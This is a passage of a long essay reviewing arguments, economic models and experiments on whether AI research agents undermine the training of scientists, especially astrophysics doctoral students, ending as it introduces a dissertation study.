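Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. Under "let-them-cook", astrophysicists would encourage agents to conceive, carry out and publish projects, and would mostly read the results. He thinks the Denario project explicitly proposes this, although its makers describe Denario as an assistant. He concedes that the policy would deliver many of the benefits of astrophysics, including new knowledge and material for a public that loves the subject. But he argues that people would stop doing astrophysics and so stop becoming astrophysicists, until eventually there were none.

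He doesn't think that people and agents could simply work side by side either, because of the difference in speed. A model takes minutes over a project that takes a good human team months, which he puts at a factor of about 10⁵. American astronomers already control enough computers to run perhaps 10⁴ copies at once. Multiplying the two gives

10⁵ × 10⁴ = 10⁹

so agents could write papers at up to a billion times the rate of one person. Astrophysicists have a duty to check and cite work that bears on their own, and they couldn't begin to keep up.

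Hogg invites readers to find the mistake in this argument. He suggests that there may not be a billion good project ideas each year, but replies that even then, agents would get to most of the good ideas before people did.

The factor of 10⁵ looks too high for existing systems. FARS, at one paper every 2.3 hours, is about 4,000 times as fast as a student who writes one a year. Ten thousand copies at that speed would write 38 million papers a year. If there are 5,000 astrophysicists, each would have about 7,600 papers a year to read, so the conclusion holds even at this much lower speed.

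Money is a more serious limit. The automated psychology studies by Wehr and colleagues cost $114 each to process. At that price, 38 million papers would cost over $4 billion a year, more than anyone is likely to spend on astronomy papers that go unread. A budget of $10 million would buy about 88,000 papers, or 18 for each astrophysicist. Checking that many would be a heavy load, but a field could survive it. The danger grows as the price falls, and some of it is already present at journals. Ethan Vishniac, who edits the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions from outside the known community keep rising and that reviewers are harder to find.

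"Ban-and-punish" would forbid language models for all but the most menial tasks. It would leave student training as it was in 2019, so it fits most of Hogg's principles. But the field would have to police itself, which would get harder as machine-written work became harder to recognise. A ban would also violate academic freedom, which Hogg thinks students deserve as well as professors, and would waste public money wherever an agent is more efficient.

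Hogg believes a middle way exists but doesn't claim to have found it. He passes on two suggestions from colleagues. One is to ask a model only for help one would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author, such as speeding up code but not writing it. The other is never to ask people to read a text that took much less time to write than it takes to read. His only firm position is that scientists must disclose how they used a model, perhaps by publishing every exchange.

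### Students as cheap labour

Hogg's critics doubt that universities currently treat students as ends in themselves. *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them*, a blog post Vass wrote with Claude, points to low pay and to students' dependence on one supervisor for funding, topics and references. Vass also objects that if the results of astrophysics don't matter, as Hogg's argument implies, governments should stop paying for it. He adds that no funding agency would accept that its grants exist to develop people.

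At least one funder apparently accepts something close to that. According to Hogg, the Max Planck Society in Germany supports astrophysics explicitly because it trains a technical workforce, and most people with doctorates in the subject go on to other technical jobs. But this defence works only while employers want the skills that astrophysics teaches, and many of those are data analysis skills, which agents also have.

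Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, welcomes the disruption. He assumes that most astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. He calls both assumptions extreme. If both are true, agents will take over the routine papers and free people for creative work. Postdoctoral jobs and most doctoral places would probably disappear, since professors would have no reason to hire people for routine tasks. Rao doesn't regret this much, because he thinks the present system lures young people into badly paid work with a small chance of a permanent post. People would instead earn their doctorates while employed as astrophysicists.

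The assumption about AI already looks doubtful, because Claude did more than write up the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it's hard to see why astrophysics should be out of reach if number theory is not. Rao's plan also requires an institute to give a secure job to somebody who can't yet do research. Hogg admits that the usual research grant may be unethical, because it pays for students while promising results from them, so he and his critics disagree less on this point than they seem to. If students are there to produce results, an agent can produce those results more cheaply.

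### Alice and Bob

In March 2026, Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, took up Hogg's argument in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, an essay on his blog Ergosphere. He imagines a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that should take a student about a year but that the professor could finish in a month or two.

Alice reads the papers with a pencil, gets stuck, and keeps fixing her code until it gives sensible results. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, explain the statistics, fix the code and write the article. The professor can't tell their weekly reports apart, and both students' papers are sound and appear in a decent journal after minor revisions. But Alice can now write an analysis from scratch and sense from a plot that the scale is wrong, while Bob, without the agent, is still at the level of a first-year student.

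Bob uses an agent because hiring committees count papers, not because he is lazy or stupid. The agent may let him finish three papers in the time that one would take him by hand. His department has little reason to object, because papers bring in funding and most students leave the field anyway.

The essay's main claim is that grunt work can't be separated from learning. Karamanis argues that Schwartz could safely hand it to Claude only because he had already done decades of it himself. A student can't know in advance which afternoon of debugging will matter, and may find out only three years later, while working on another problem. Karamanis objects to students letting an agent choose the method or decide what the data mean. He doesn't object to asking a model for a forgotten command, and he uses agents himself.

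Karamanis doesn't discuss one difficulty with the story. Alice's advantage is that she notices mistakes. If Bob's agent had made mistakes, his paper should have been worse than hers, and if it had made none, the use of her skill is less obvious. The story makes sense if the difference shows up later. The supervisor knows that a first project is solvable, so a good agent may well get it right. In five years Alice and Bob will be choosing problems that nobody has solved, where the agent is more likely to be wrong and no supervisor will check its work.

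The thought experiment also assumes what it's meant to show, that Bob learned nothing in a year of working with an agent. Only experiments can measure how much a real student would lose. Vass sensibly points out that a thorough oral examination would have shown the professor the difference between the two students, and that a department whose examinations can't do this has stopped testing understanding.

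### Truth, whoever finds it

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads a group on AI at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cares more about the answers than Hogg does. Sokol had been looking at a glass photographic plate from 1934 on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert, one of Harvard's human "computers", had marked hundreds of galaxies in a cluster by hand. Her work helped to show that the cluster held more mass than was visible, an early hint of dark matter. Sokol asked Garraffo what would happen if people no longer made such discoveries.

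She replied that she loves chasing the truth. Marking the plate had clearly been tedious, and she finds a theory like general relativity more romantic than the moment somebody thought of it. She thinks astronomers should use a tool if it finds such truths faster and better. Holding back the truth so that people can have the pleasure of discovering it would be "very narcissistic, in a way".

This is a good reply to Hogg's claim about motives, since it shows that at least one astrophysicist does want the answers, but it's a weaker reply to his worry about training. Garraffo had asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude produced a paper that looked impressive but only restated known ideas in a complicated way. She could see this because she had trained as a pen-and-paper theorist. Models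 have improved since that spring, but someone who wants the truth still has to be able to recognise it, either personally or with a test as reliable as Lean.

Her preference is also more moderate than her reply suggests. She said that, ideally, the models would become good enough to solve her black-hole problem and then stop improving, so that people would still choose the questions and interpret the answers.

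Hogg's argument changes most in medicine. He accepts that if a science has clinical value, one can weigh harm to researchers against the good it does for patients, and Karamanis agrees that a cure for Alzheimer's would be just as welcome from a machine. If agents delivered a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year two years sooner, they would save 2,000 lives, which would outweigh any student's education.

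A medical school can still defend training, but only on the grounds that it benefits patients. If nobody in 2045 can tell a sound trial from a faulty one, patients will die as a result, offsetting some of the lives that agents saved earlier. Wrong results in medicine are eventually exposed when patients don't recover, though only after terrible harm. In astronomy, a wrong result can stand for decades unless somebody is competent enough to doubt it. Astronomy may therefore depend more than medicine on well-trained people to keep its results right, even though those results matter less.

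### Paying for training with menial work

The economists start from a problem that Gary Becker described in the 1960s. A firm that teaches an employee general skills can lose her to a rival, so it has little reason to pay for the teaching. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano, explains how professional firms got around this. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, so her routine work paid for her training while she was still there. If AI reviews the contracts, her work no longer brings in the money to pay for her training.

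*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) analyzes when such careers survive. It extends a model without AI from *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), in which a novice has no money and no court can enforce a promise to pay later. She can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the expert teaches her gradually, always holding back enough to make her stay, and keeps all her output until the training is complete.

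Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained person, r the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future, and T the length of the training in years. A novice with s years to go will stay only if leaving now would earn her no more than finishing, which limits her output at that point to Y × e^(−rs). Adding up what the expert collects over the whole training, and discounting it to the start, gives

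value to the expert = T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training brings the expert more years of payment, but the novice has to start from a lower level. The best length for the expert is T = 1/r, and the novice then starts with an output of Y/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.72.

AI adds a floor, because nobody needs a novice who does less than the machine does almost for nothing. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as

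output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e, the usual starting level of Y/e is already above the floor. Training lasts as long as before, and the expert earns at least as much from it. If the ratio is below e, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start to lift the novice above the floor. That leaves less to sell, so training is shorter.

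Some invented figures for a law firm, with a discount rate of 20% a year, show both cases.

| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of a fully trained lawyer | $100,000 | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | – | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Expertise leverage ratio | – | 5 | 1.4 |
| Yearly output when training starts | $37,000 | $55,000 | $80,000 |
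| Length of training | 5 years | 5 years | 1.6 years |
| Value to the firm of training one person | $184,000 | $276,000 | $127,000 |

If recruiting and settling in each trainee costs the firm $150,000, it hires before AI and in the case above the threshold, but not in the case below it. When the ratio falls below e, the career path is no longer guaranteed to survive, but it doesn't always end. For example, with a trained lawyer at $150,000 and a floor of $75,000, the ratio is only 2, but training one person is still worth $260,000 to the firm, more than before AI.

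The definition of the ratio has changed between versions. The earlier abstract by Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's output with AI by the output of AI alone, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article about the research, still uses that definition. The revised ratio is lower if a barely competent novice with an AI tool produces much more than the tool alone, so a profession that looked safe under the earlier definition may not be safe under the revised one.

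Nobody seems to know the ratio for any profession. Garicano said in a podcast by the research group Epoch AI that his paper was theoretical and that he hoped others would measure the ratio. The host, Anson Ho, doubted that a measurement would stay valid for three years, given how fast AI models change, and Garicano agreed.

### Does the bargain exist in a university?

The result depends on the novice having only her work to offer in exchange for training. At universities, grants often pay students, so their training already has outside funding. Kellogg Insight mentions grants and loans among the remedies for firms. Doctoral training should therefore be safer than a junior post at a law firm.

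How much safer a student is depends on what the grant is for. A fellowship that she wins for her own education doesn't require her to be cheaper than an agent. With a project grant, the professor promises the funder certain results and can choose whether to spend the money on a student or on computing. Her training then depends again on the value of her work, which agents reduce just as they do at the law firm. A funder that wants to protect training could move money from project grants to fellowships, or say how much of a project grant must go to students.

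This model differs more fundamentally from Karamanis's essay in why students do menial work. In the 2013 model, an expert could hand over all his knowledge on the first day, and training takes years only because he wants to be paid, which the student does by working for him. Karamanis thinks students learn by doing the work. Money would therefore solve the problem that worries Garicano and Rayo, but in Karamanis's view a student whose training somebody else pays for would still learn little if an agent did the work.

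*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models apprentices who work inefficiently hard on two kinds of task, those that complement the knowledge they are acquiring and those unrelated to it. Finding out why a simulation gives an impossible answer complements what a student is learning, while cleaning electrodes overnight soon becomes unrelated to it. A supervisor could assign the cleaning to AI agents and leave the simulation to the student, at least where she can tell in advance which kind of task each one is.

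Ho raised the most damaging objection to Garicano and Rayo's model on the podcast. The model assumes that AI gains abilities in the same order as people, doing first what a novice can do and later what an expert can. But AI does well at some tasks that people find hard and badly at some they find easy, as it did in Schwartz's project. Garicano conceded that if AI did the difficult tasks and anyone could correct the rest, "this would be a different world". He thinks this assumption is still fair for law and consulting, because a person needs more knowledge than the AI to notice its mistakes, a level he calls the supervision threshold.

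He also suggested that firms might hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review the AI's output. In his own teaching, first-year master's students have to master the basics for a handwritten exam, and second-year students have to use AI. Karamanis sees a similar order in his own research group, where the people who use agents well learned the work before the tools arrived.

### Who learns from whom

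In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) finds that automation can do harm even if every junior still gets a job. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert, picks up her tacit knowledge on the job, and becomes equally skilled. Each expert needs several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, so the best experts pass on their skill to several successors, and this is what makes the economy grow.

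Suppose that 12 novices want places and every expert needs four novices. The three best experts, with skills of 10, 8 and 6, take them all, so the next generation has an average skill of 8. Then machines take over some of the routine tasks, and each expert needs only three novices. The three novices who lose their places go to a fourth expert, with a skill of 4, who previously had none. Nobody is unemployed, and output rises at once because four experts are now at work. But the next generation has an average skill of only 7, and its members will be worse mentors.

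Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best experts enough time for each to run two projects with three novices per project, the experts with skills of 10 and 8 take all 12 novices, and the average rises to 9. Ide calls this the scale effect. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though he acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet on which mentors the displaced novices end up with.

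The slowdown comes from the assumption that tacit knowledge passes only between people who work together. The loss of welfare also requires that wages can't fall below zero. Novices would be willing to pay a top expert to keep their places, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their skills, because a bank can't repossess them. They can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable.

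Much of this fits universities well. More students want to work with leading scientists than those scientists can take, and stipends don't fall far enough to remove the excess. If a famous professor replaces two of her six students with agents, the two will probably find supervisors elsewhere, leaving the total number of doctoral students unchanged. Unlike Ide's novices, however, a student with her own fellowship can offer to work in a top group at no cost to the professor. A brilliant scientist may also be a poor teacher. Doctoral students learn from postdocs, other students and visitors as well, so they depend less on one person than the novices in the model do.

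Evidence that AI can itself convey some tacit knowledge challenges the central assumption. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) cites a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34%, apparently by passing on the practices of the best staff. If research agents could do the same, a student in a weak group would get some of the benefit of being in a strong one. Customer support is a favourable case, though, because thousands of recorded conversations show what the best staff do, while there is no such record of what a good experimentalist notices and decides to ignore.

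### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

A 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar concerns effort more than jobs. When people work something out for themselves, they learn what they need for their own problem and also add a little to what everyone knows. An agent that gives good answers saves them the effort, but they then no longer make that addition to shared knowledge. According to Ide's summary of the result, agents can erode the stock of public knowledge, which can collapse if the agents are accurate enough.

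A toy version with invented numbers shows how the collapse can happen suddenly. Let S be the stock of shared knowledge, which starts at 100. Each year a tenth of it goes out of date, and people's own studies add 10, so it stays at 100. Studying a problem oneself is worth more when there is more shared knowledge to build on and less when the agent is accurate, so let its value be

S × (1 − accuracy of the agent)

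and let the effort cost 20. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, studying is worth 30, and people go on doing it. With one that is right 85% of the time, it is worth only 15, so they stop, and the stock shrinks by a tenth every year. After ten years it is down to 35.

Returning to the old agent reverses the decline only if it happens early enough. If the better agent disappears after three years, the stock is still 73, studying is worth 22, and people start studying again. After four years the stock is 66, and studying is worth slightly less than it costs even with the old agent, so nobody starts again and the stock keeps falling. Each person chooses sensibly throughout, but none considers what their own effort would have added for the others.

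That last assumption is crucial, and science was set up so that it would not hold. Scientists earn jobs and reputations by publishing, so they have a reason to add to shared knowledge that the people in the model lack. The assumption fits better where scientists gain nothing by sharing what they know. The ecologist who knows that her loggers run dry in hot summers might warn a colleague who uses the same type of logger, but no journal will publish the warning. If agents plan the fieldwork and analyse the data, she may never learn about the problem.

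Another objection is that agents add to shared knowledge themselves, as they did with the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Whether this keeps the stock of shared knowledge from declining depends on who has to understand it. Mathematicians can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but until they understand it, few of them can build on it without an agent.

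### How long a field would take to notice

Hollis Robbins, a humanities scholar, objects that generations of scientists overlap, so in a real field knowledge doesn't vanish when one group of students fails to learn. Professors stay for decades, remember how things worked, and can change course when their new students turn out to be helpless. This makes a sudden collapse less likely than in the toy model.

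Overlap can also hide the problem, as a model of the pipeline from juniors to seniors helps to show. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) measures the rate at which a firm produces seniors, compared with the rate before AI, by multiplying three things: the number of juniors, the share of their practice that they do without AI, and the share of tasks that AI can't yet be trusted with. Suppose a field had ten juniors who did everything themselves. Now it has eight, who use agents for half of their practice, and agents can handle 60% of the tasks. The index is

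(8 × 0.5 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.16

so the field produces new seniors at 16% of the old rate. If 3% of seniors retire each year, 78% of the original number will still be there after ten years, and about half after thirty. For the first decade the field will probably look healthier than ever, because its experienced people have agents and few of them have left.

*The Capability Transfer* disagrees with Karamanis about what those juniors should practise. An earlier draft counted practice on the juniors' ordinary tasks, but the October version rejects that measure, arguing that routine practice builds only a fluency that the tool already supplies. It says people become seniors by working on problems where the tool can't be trusted. It suggests "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work on some of those problems unaided, although they will do them worse than a senior would.

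For a doctoral student, this would mean starting on harder problems than the traditional first project. But open-ended problems are too difficult for most second-year students. A student may need some routine practice before she can make progress on a hard problem. If so, skipping that practice would leave her no better prepared than Bob.

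## Experiments on what people learn when AI does the work

Karamanis assumes in the story that Bob learned nothing while his agent did the work. Researchers can test this on real people by giving AI help to randomly chosen members of a group and later testing everyone without it. Because the help is assigned at random, those who get it and those who don't should otherwise be alike, so the AI is the most likely cause of any large difference in scores.

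### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, working as fast as possible. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

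The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reported that they scored 50% on the quiz and the others scored 67%. The company had no commercial reason to want this result. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI did better than the average person with it. Because the sample was only 52 people, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

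The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor of agents needs. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI, compared with one with the assistant. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them probably taught the concepts in the quiz. Participants who retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but scored about the same.

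Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
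| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows average 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the last three rows average 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and someone who already half understands a library is more likely to ask a good question about it, so the gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The comparison with the group without AI also favors the first three rows, because that group's average includes its weaker members. So Anthropic doesn't claim that these patterns of use caused the scores.

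### A plain chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomised the kind of help pupils received. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics problems and then took an exam on their own, within the same 90-minute session. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

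One group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Another used the same model with added instructions, written with input from teachers, to give pupils hints instead of the answer. A third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't lead to a measurable gain in the exam. Work done with AI is weak evidence of what a person has learned, which was also the professor's problem with Alice's and Bob's weekly reports.

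PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as the others, and that those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done. The study used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should make them better tutors but also more tempting sources of answers.

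### Ten minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension for 10 to 15 minutes, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get a solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they were free to skip.

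| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the group with AI who were bad at fractions could solve three by copying from it. As a result, they excluded 41 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the practice, and the gap in solved problems fell from 16 percentage points to 6.

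Liu and colleagues also conclude that AI makes people give up sooner. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in how often people skipped problems in the second fraction experiment could be due to chance. Nobody lost money by skipping a problem, so some people may have stopped trying once they no longer had the AI's help. This loss of motivation would still matter for a student who has to keep going when the agent fails, but it isn't the same as being unable to do fractions.

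The second experiment also shows that comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading. Those who said they had used it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they had used it for hints solved 76%. But people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Neither group used AI, so AI can't explain the difference. The people who chose not to use it must have done better for other reasons, even though the groups had scored about the same beforehand. The patterns among the Trio programmers may be misleading for the same reason.

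### Thirty months in Chinese schools

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, June 2026) is a much longer study. It followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. Pupils reported when they had started using AI, and the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with pupils who never used it. The study did not randomly assign AI use.

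Within about six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college, which test several years of material, fell more slowly. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the drop reached 24% in the high school exam and 18% in the college exam.

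Most of the loss was among pupils who seemed to be having AI do their homework. After five months of use, 81% of users finished assignments faster than the fastest pupils without AI. Users who still spent as long on homework as other pupils did about as well as them in exams. Pupils with the highest starting marks lost more (24%) than those with the lowest (16%).

The main objection to studies like this is that a pupil who loses interest in school might both take up AI and do worse in exams. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups' marks had moved together until the month of first use, and that pupils who didn't use AI almost never had falls this large. These are good replies, but the size of the effect is still hard to believe, because the lost homework time was only 5 or 6% of the pupils' weekly study time. The dates are also doubtful. Some pupils reported starting in October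 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the study finds that their exam scores had fallen by about a quarter by early 2023. It isn't obvious what tool could have caused this. The direction of the result fits the Turkish experiment, but the 20% figure deserves much less confidence than the sample size suggests.

### University students who learned more with AI

Several experiments at universities found that using AI either did not harm learning or improved it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. The experiment had 211 participants, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken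 without it, and the advantage remained a week later.

Others have found the same direction or no effect:

- Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool improved more on a writing test the next day than those who practised without it, although people asked to forecast the result had expected the opposite.
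- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a benefit among 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid for good results.
- Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students study a new topic with or without AI and found no overall effect on an exam without it.

Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 students. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

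What the AI replaced may be part of the explanation. In the Turkish experiment, pupils learned by solving problems, and the chatbot solved the problems for them. In the essay experiment, students could learn the topic by reading and asking about it. Contractor and Reyes found in an earlier version of the paper that students with AI shifted some of their time from writing to looking for information. A research agent can have either effect on a doctoral student. It may save her an afternoon of formatting that she then spends reading, or it may do the debugging that would have taught her how the simulation works.

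### Colonoscopies after AI

These studies are about people acquiring a skill, while the best-known evidence on losing one comes from medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of physicians in Poland who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They began using a system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the camera image. The system was available on some days but not others.

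In the three months before the AI arrived, the physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. If the two groups of patients were alike, then without the AI the physicians were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and the two groups of patients may have differed. If staff tended to use the system for higher-risk patients, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Heavier workloads could also have lowered the rate. A stronger study would give the system to a random half of the physicians for three months, then take it away and compare the two halves over the same weeks. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, wants more research to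 confirm the effect.

The physicians were trained experts, so the result is more relevant to professors than to students. It is unclear what the physicians lost. Three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 procedures. The study suggests that people who are used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it, and a physician who knew this might correct it quickly. Lenharo's other example, a 2018 study, looks more like real forgetting. Accountants who had relied on an automated system for over a decade could no longer do several routine tasks when they lost it, though that system didn't use AI.

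### From one hour to a five-year doctorate

The Trio experiment lasted about an hour, so we can't simply scale up its result to a doctorate, which lasts about five years. If we treat the quiz scores as the chance of mastering any one idea, that chance is 67% without AI and 50% with it. A student who meets the same idea five times, with a fresh chance of mastering it each time, will almost certainly master it either way (99.6% without AI and 96.9% with it). But if she needs five different ideas to solve a problem and meets each only once, her chance of mastering all five is 13.5% without AI, more than four times the 3.1% with it. The experiment is therefore consistent both with a loss that disappears and with one that grows. A doctorate involves both kinds of learning, and the entrance exams in China, which build on years of material, suggest that the second kind shouldn't be ignored.

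A doctoral student also has better reasons to learn than the people in most of these experiments. The programmers got a flat fee and might never use Trio again, while she will have to defend her thesis and build on it. But committees reward Bob's extra papers, so she is also under pressure to finish quickly.

What the tests measured matters as much as how long they lasted. A quiz has right answers that the examiner knows, but much of what a doctorate teaches is judgement, such as the ecologist's suspicion that her loggers had been out of the water. None of these experiments tested that kind of judgement, though the debugging questions came closest. A better test for science would give students an agent's finished analysis with a fault hidden in it and see who finds the fault. Students would still be able to use the agent, since that is how they will work.

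Some of the lost skills may also no longer be needed. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because AI can easily correct syntax errors, and a scientist who can't remember a Trio command has lost nothing important. Fractions are different because a pupil needs them to learn algebra. Research skills like deriving a formula by hand are harder to judge, because an agent can do the derivation faster, but Schwartz used that skill to find the agent's worst mistake.

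The experiments also tested chatbots and tutors, where a person still has to phrase a question and move the answer into her own work. Shen and Tamkin reasonably expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even less of the user, and call for experiments to test this. But agents leave logs, and Mishra-Sharma learned physics from one, so a student who reads the log may have more material to learn from than a chat provides.

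Randomised trials that last for years would be hard to run. In a pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. They solved this by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings, but no university could monitor its doctoral students' screens for five years.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

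Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking a person does. A trial can randomise the kind of help but not the amount of thinking, since a student can click through hints without thinking or check a ready-made answer carefully. Only three of the trials in the review randomised the kind of help, so the evidence for particular designs is more limited than a reader might expect from the number of studies.

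Giving hints instead of answers has the best support. The Turkish experiment tested this directly on a large group, using the same model for both versions. An older experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), also supports it. People who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received none. A laboratory could easily put a similar rule in an agent's standing instructions, but it might not work there, because a doctoral student can open a second window and ask for the answer. Companies also sell learning modes based on this idea, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but Fan found no evaluation published up to mid-2026 of what people learn from any of them.

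Another design has the learner attempt the task first and the AI comment on the attempt. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, described by Fan, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect, although nobody knows whether it carries over to research skills. The comments also have to be specific. Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback among 329 students over a semester. Direct suggestions roughly tripled the odds that a student would revise her work, compared with questions that only prompted her to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. More revision does not necessarily mean more learning, but a beginner who gets only questions may not know what to do next.

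Making people wait for the AI is a weaker version of the same idea. Fischer and colleagues included a group that had to read the material alone before the AI tutor became available. They report a benefit from AI tutoring as a whole, which doesn't establish that the waiting helped.

There is little evidence that people learn more when they have to explain an AI's result, although the idea is intuitive. The programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood it scored highest, but there were only two of them. In the essay experiment, according to Fan, students who asked AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their advantage when they had to work without it. Both groups chose their own approach, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the fraction experiment. A department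 could test the idea by having a random half of its students explain each agent-written analysis to their supervisor without notes, then giving all students the same faulty analysis to check at the end of the year.

The ecologist's student could use these designs with little extra work. Before the agent investigates the stream that seems to have cooled by forty degrees, she could spend perhaps half an hour writing down what she thinks went wrong and having the agent comment on her guess. Her supervisor would probably have to insist on it, though, because the pupils with the plain chatbot thought they were learning as much as everyone else and so saw no reason to change how they worked.

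## Dissertations, journal submissions and surveys of young researchers

Few experiments last as long as a doctorate, but nearly every doctorate ends in a dissertation that researchers can search for signs of AI. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) searched the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. Judging by the annual census of new doctorates, their sample includes nearly everyone in the life, physical and mathematical sciences and 85% of the engineers.

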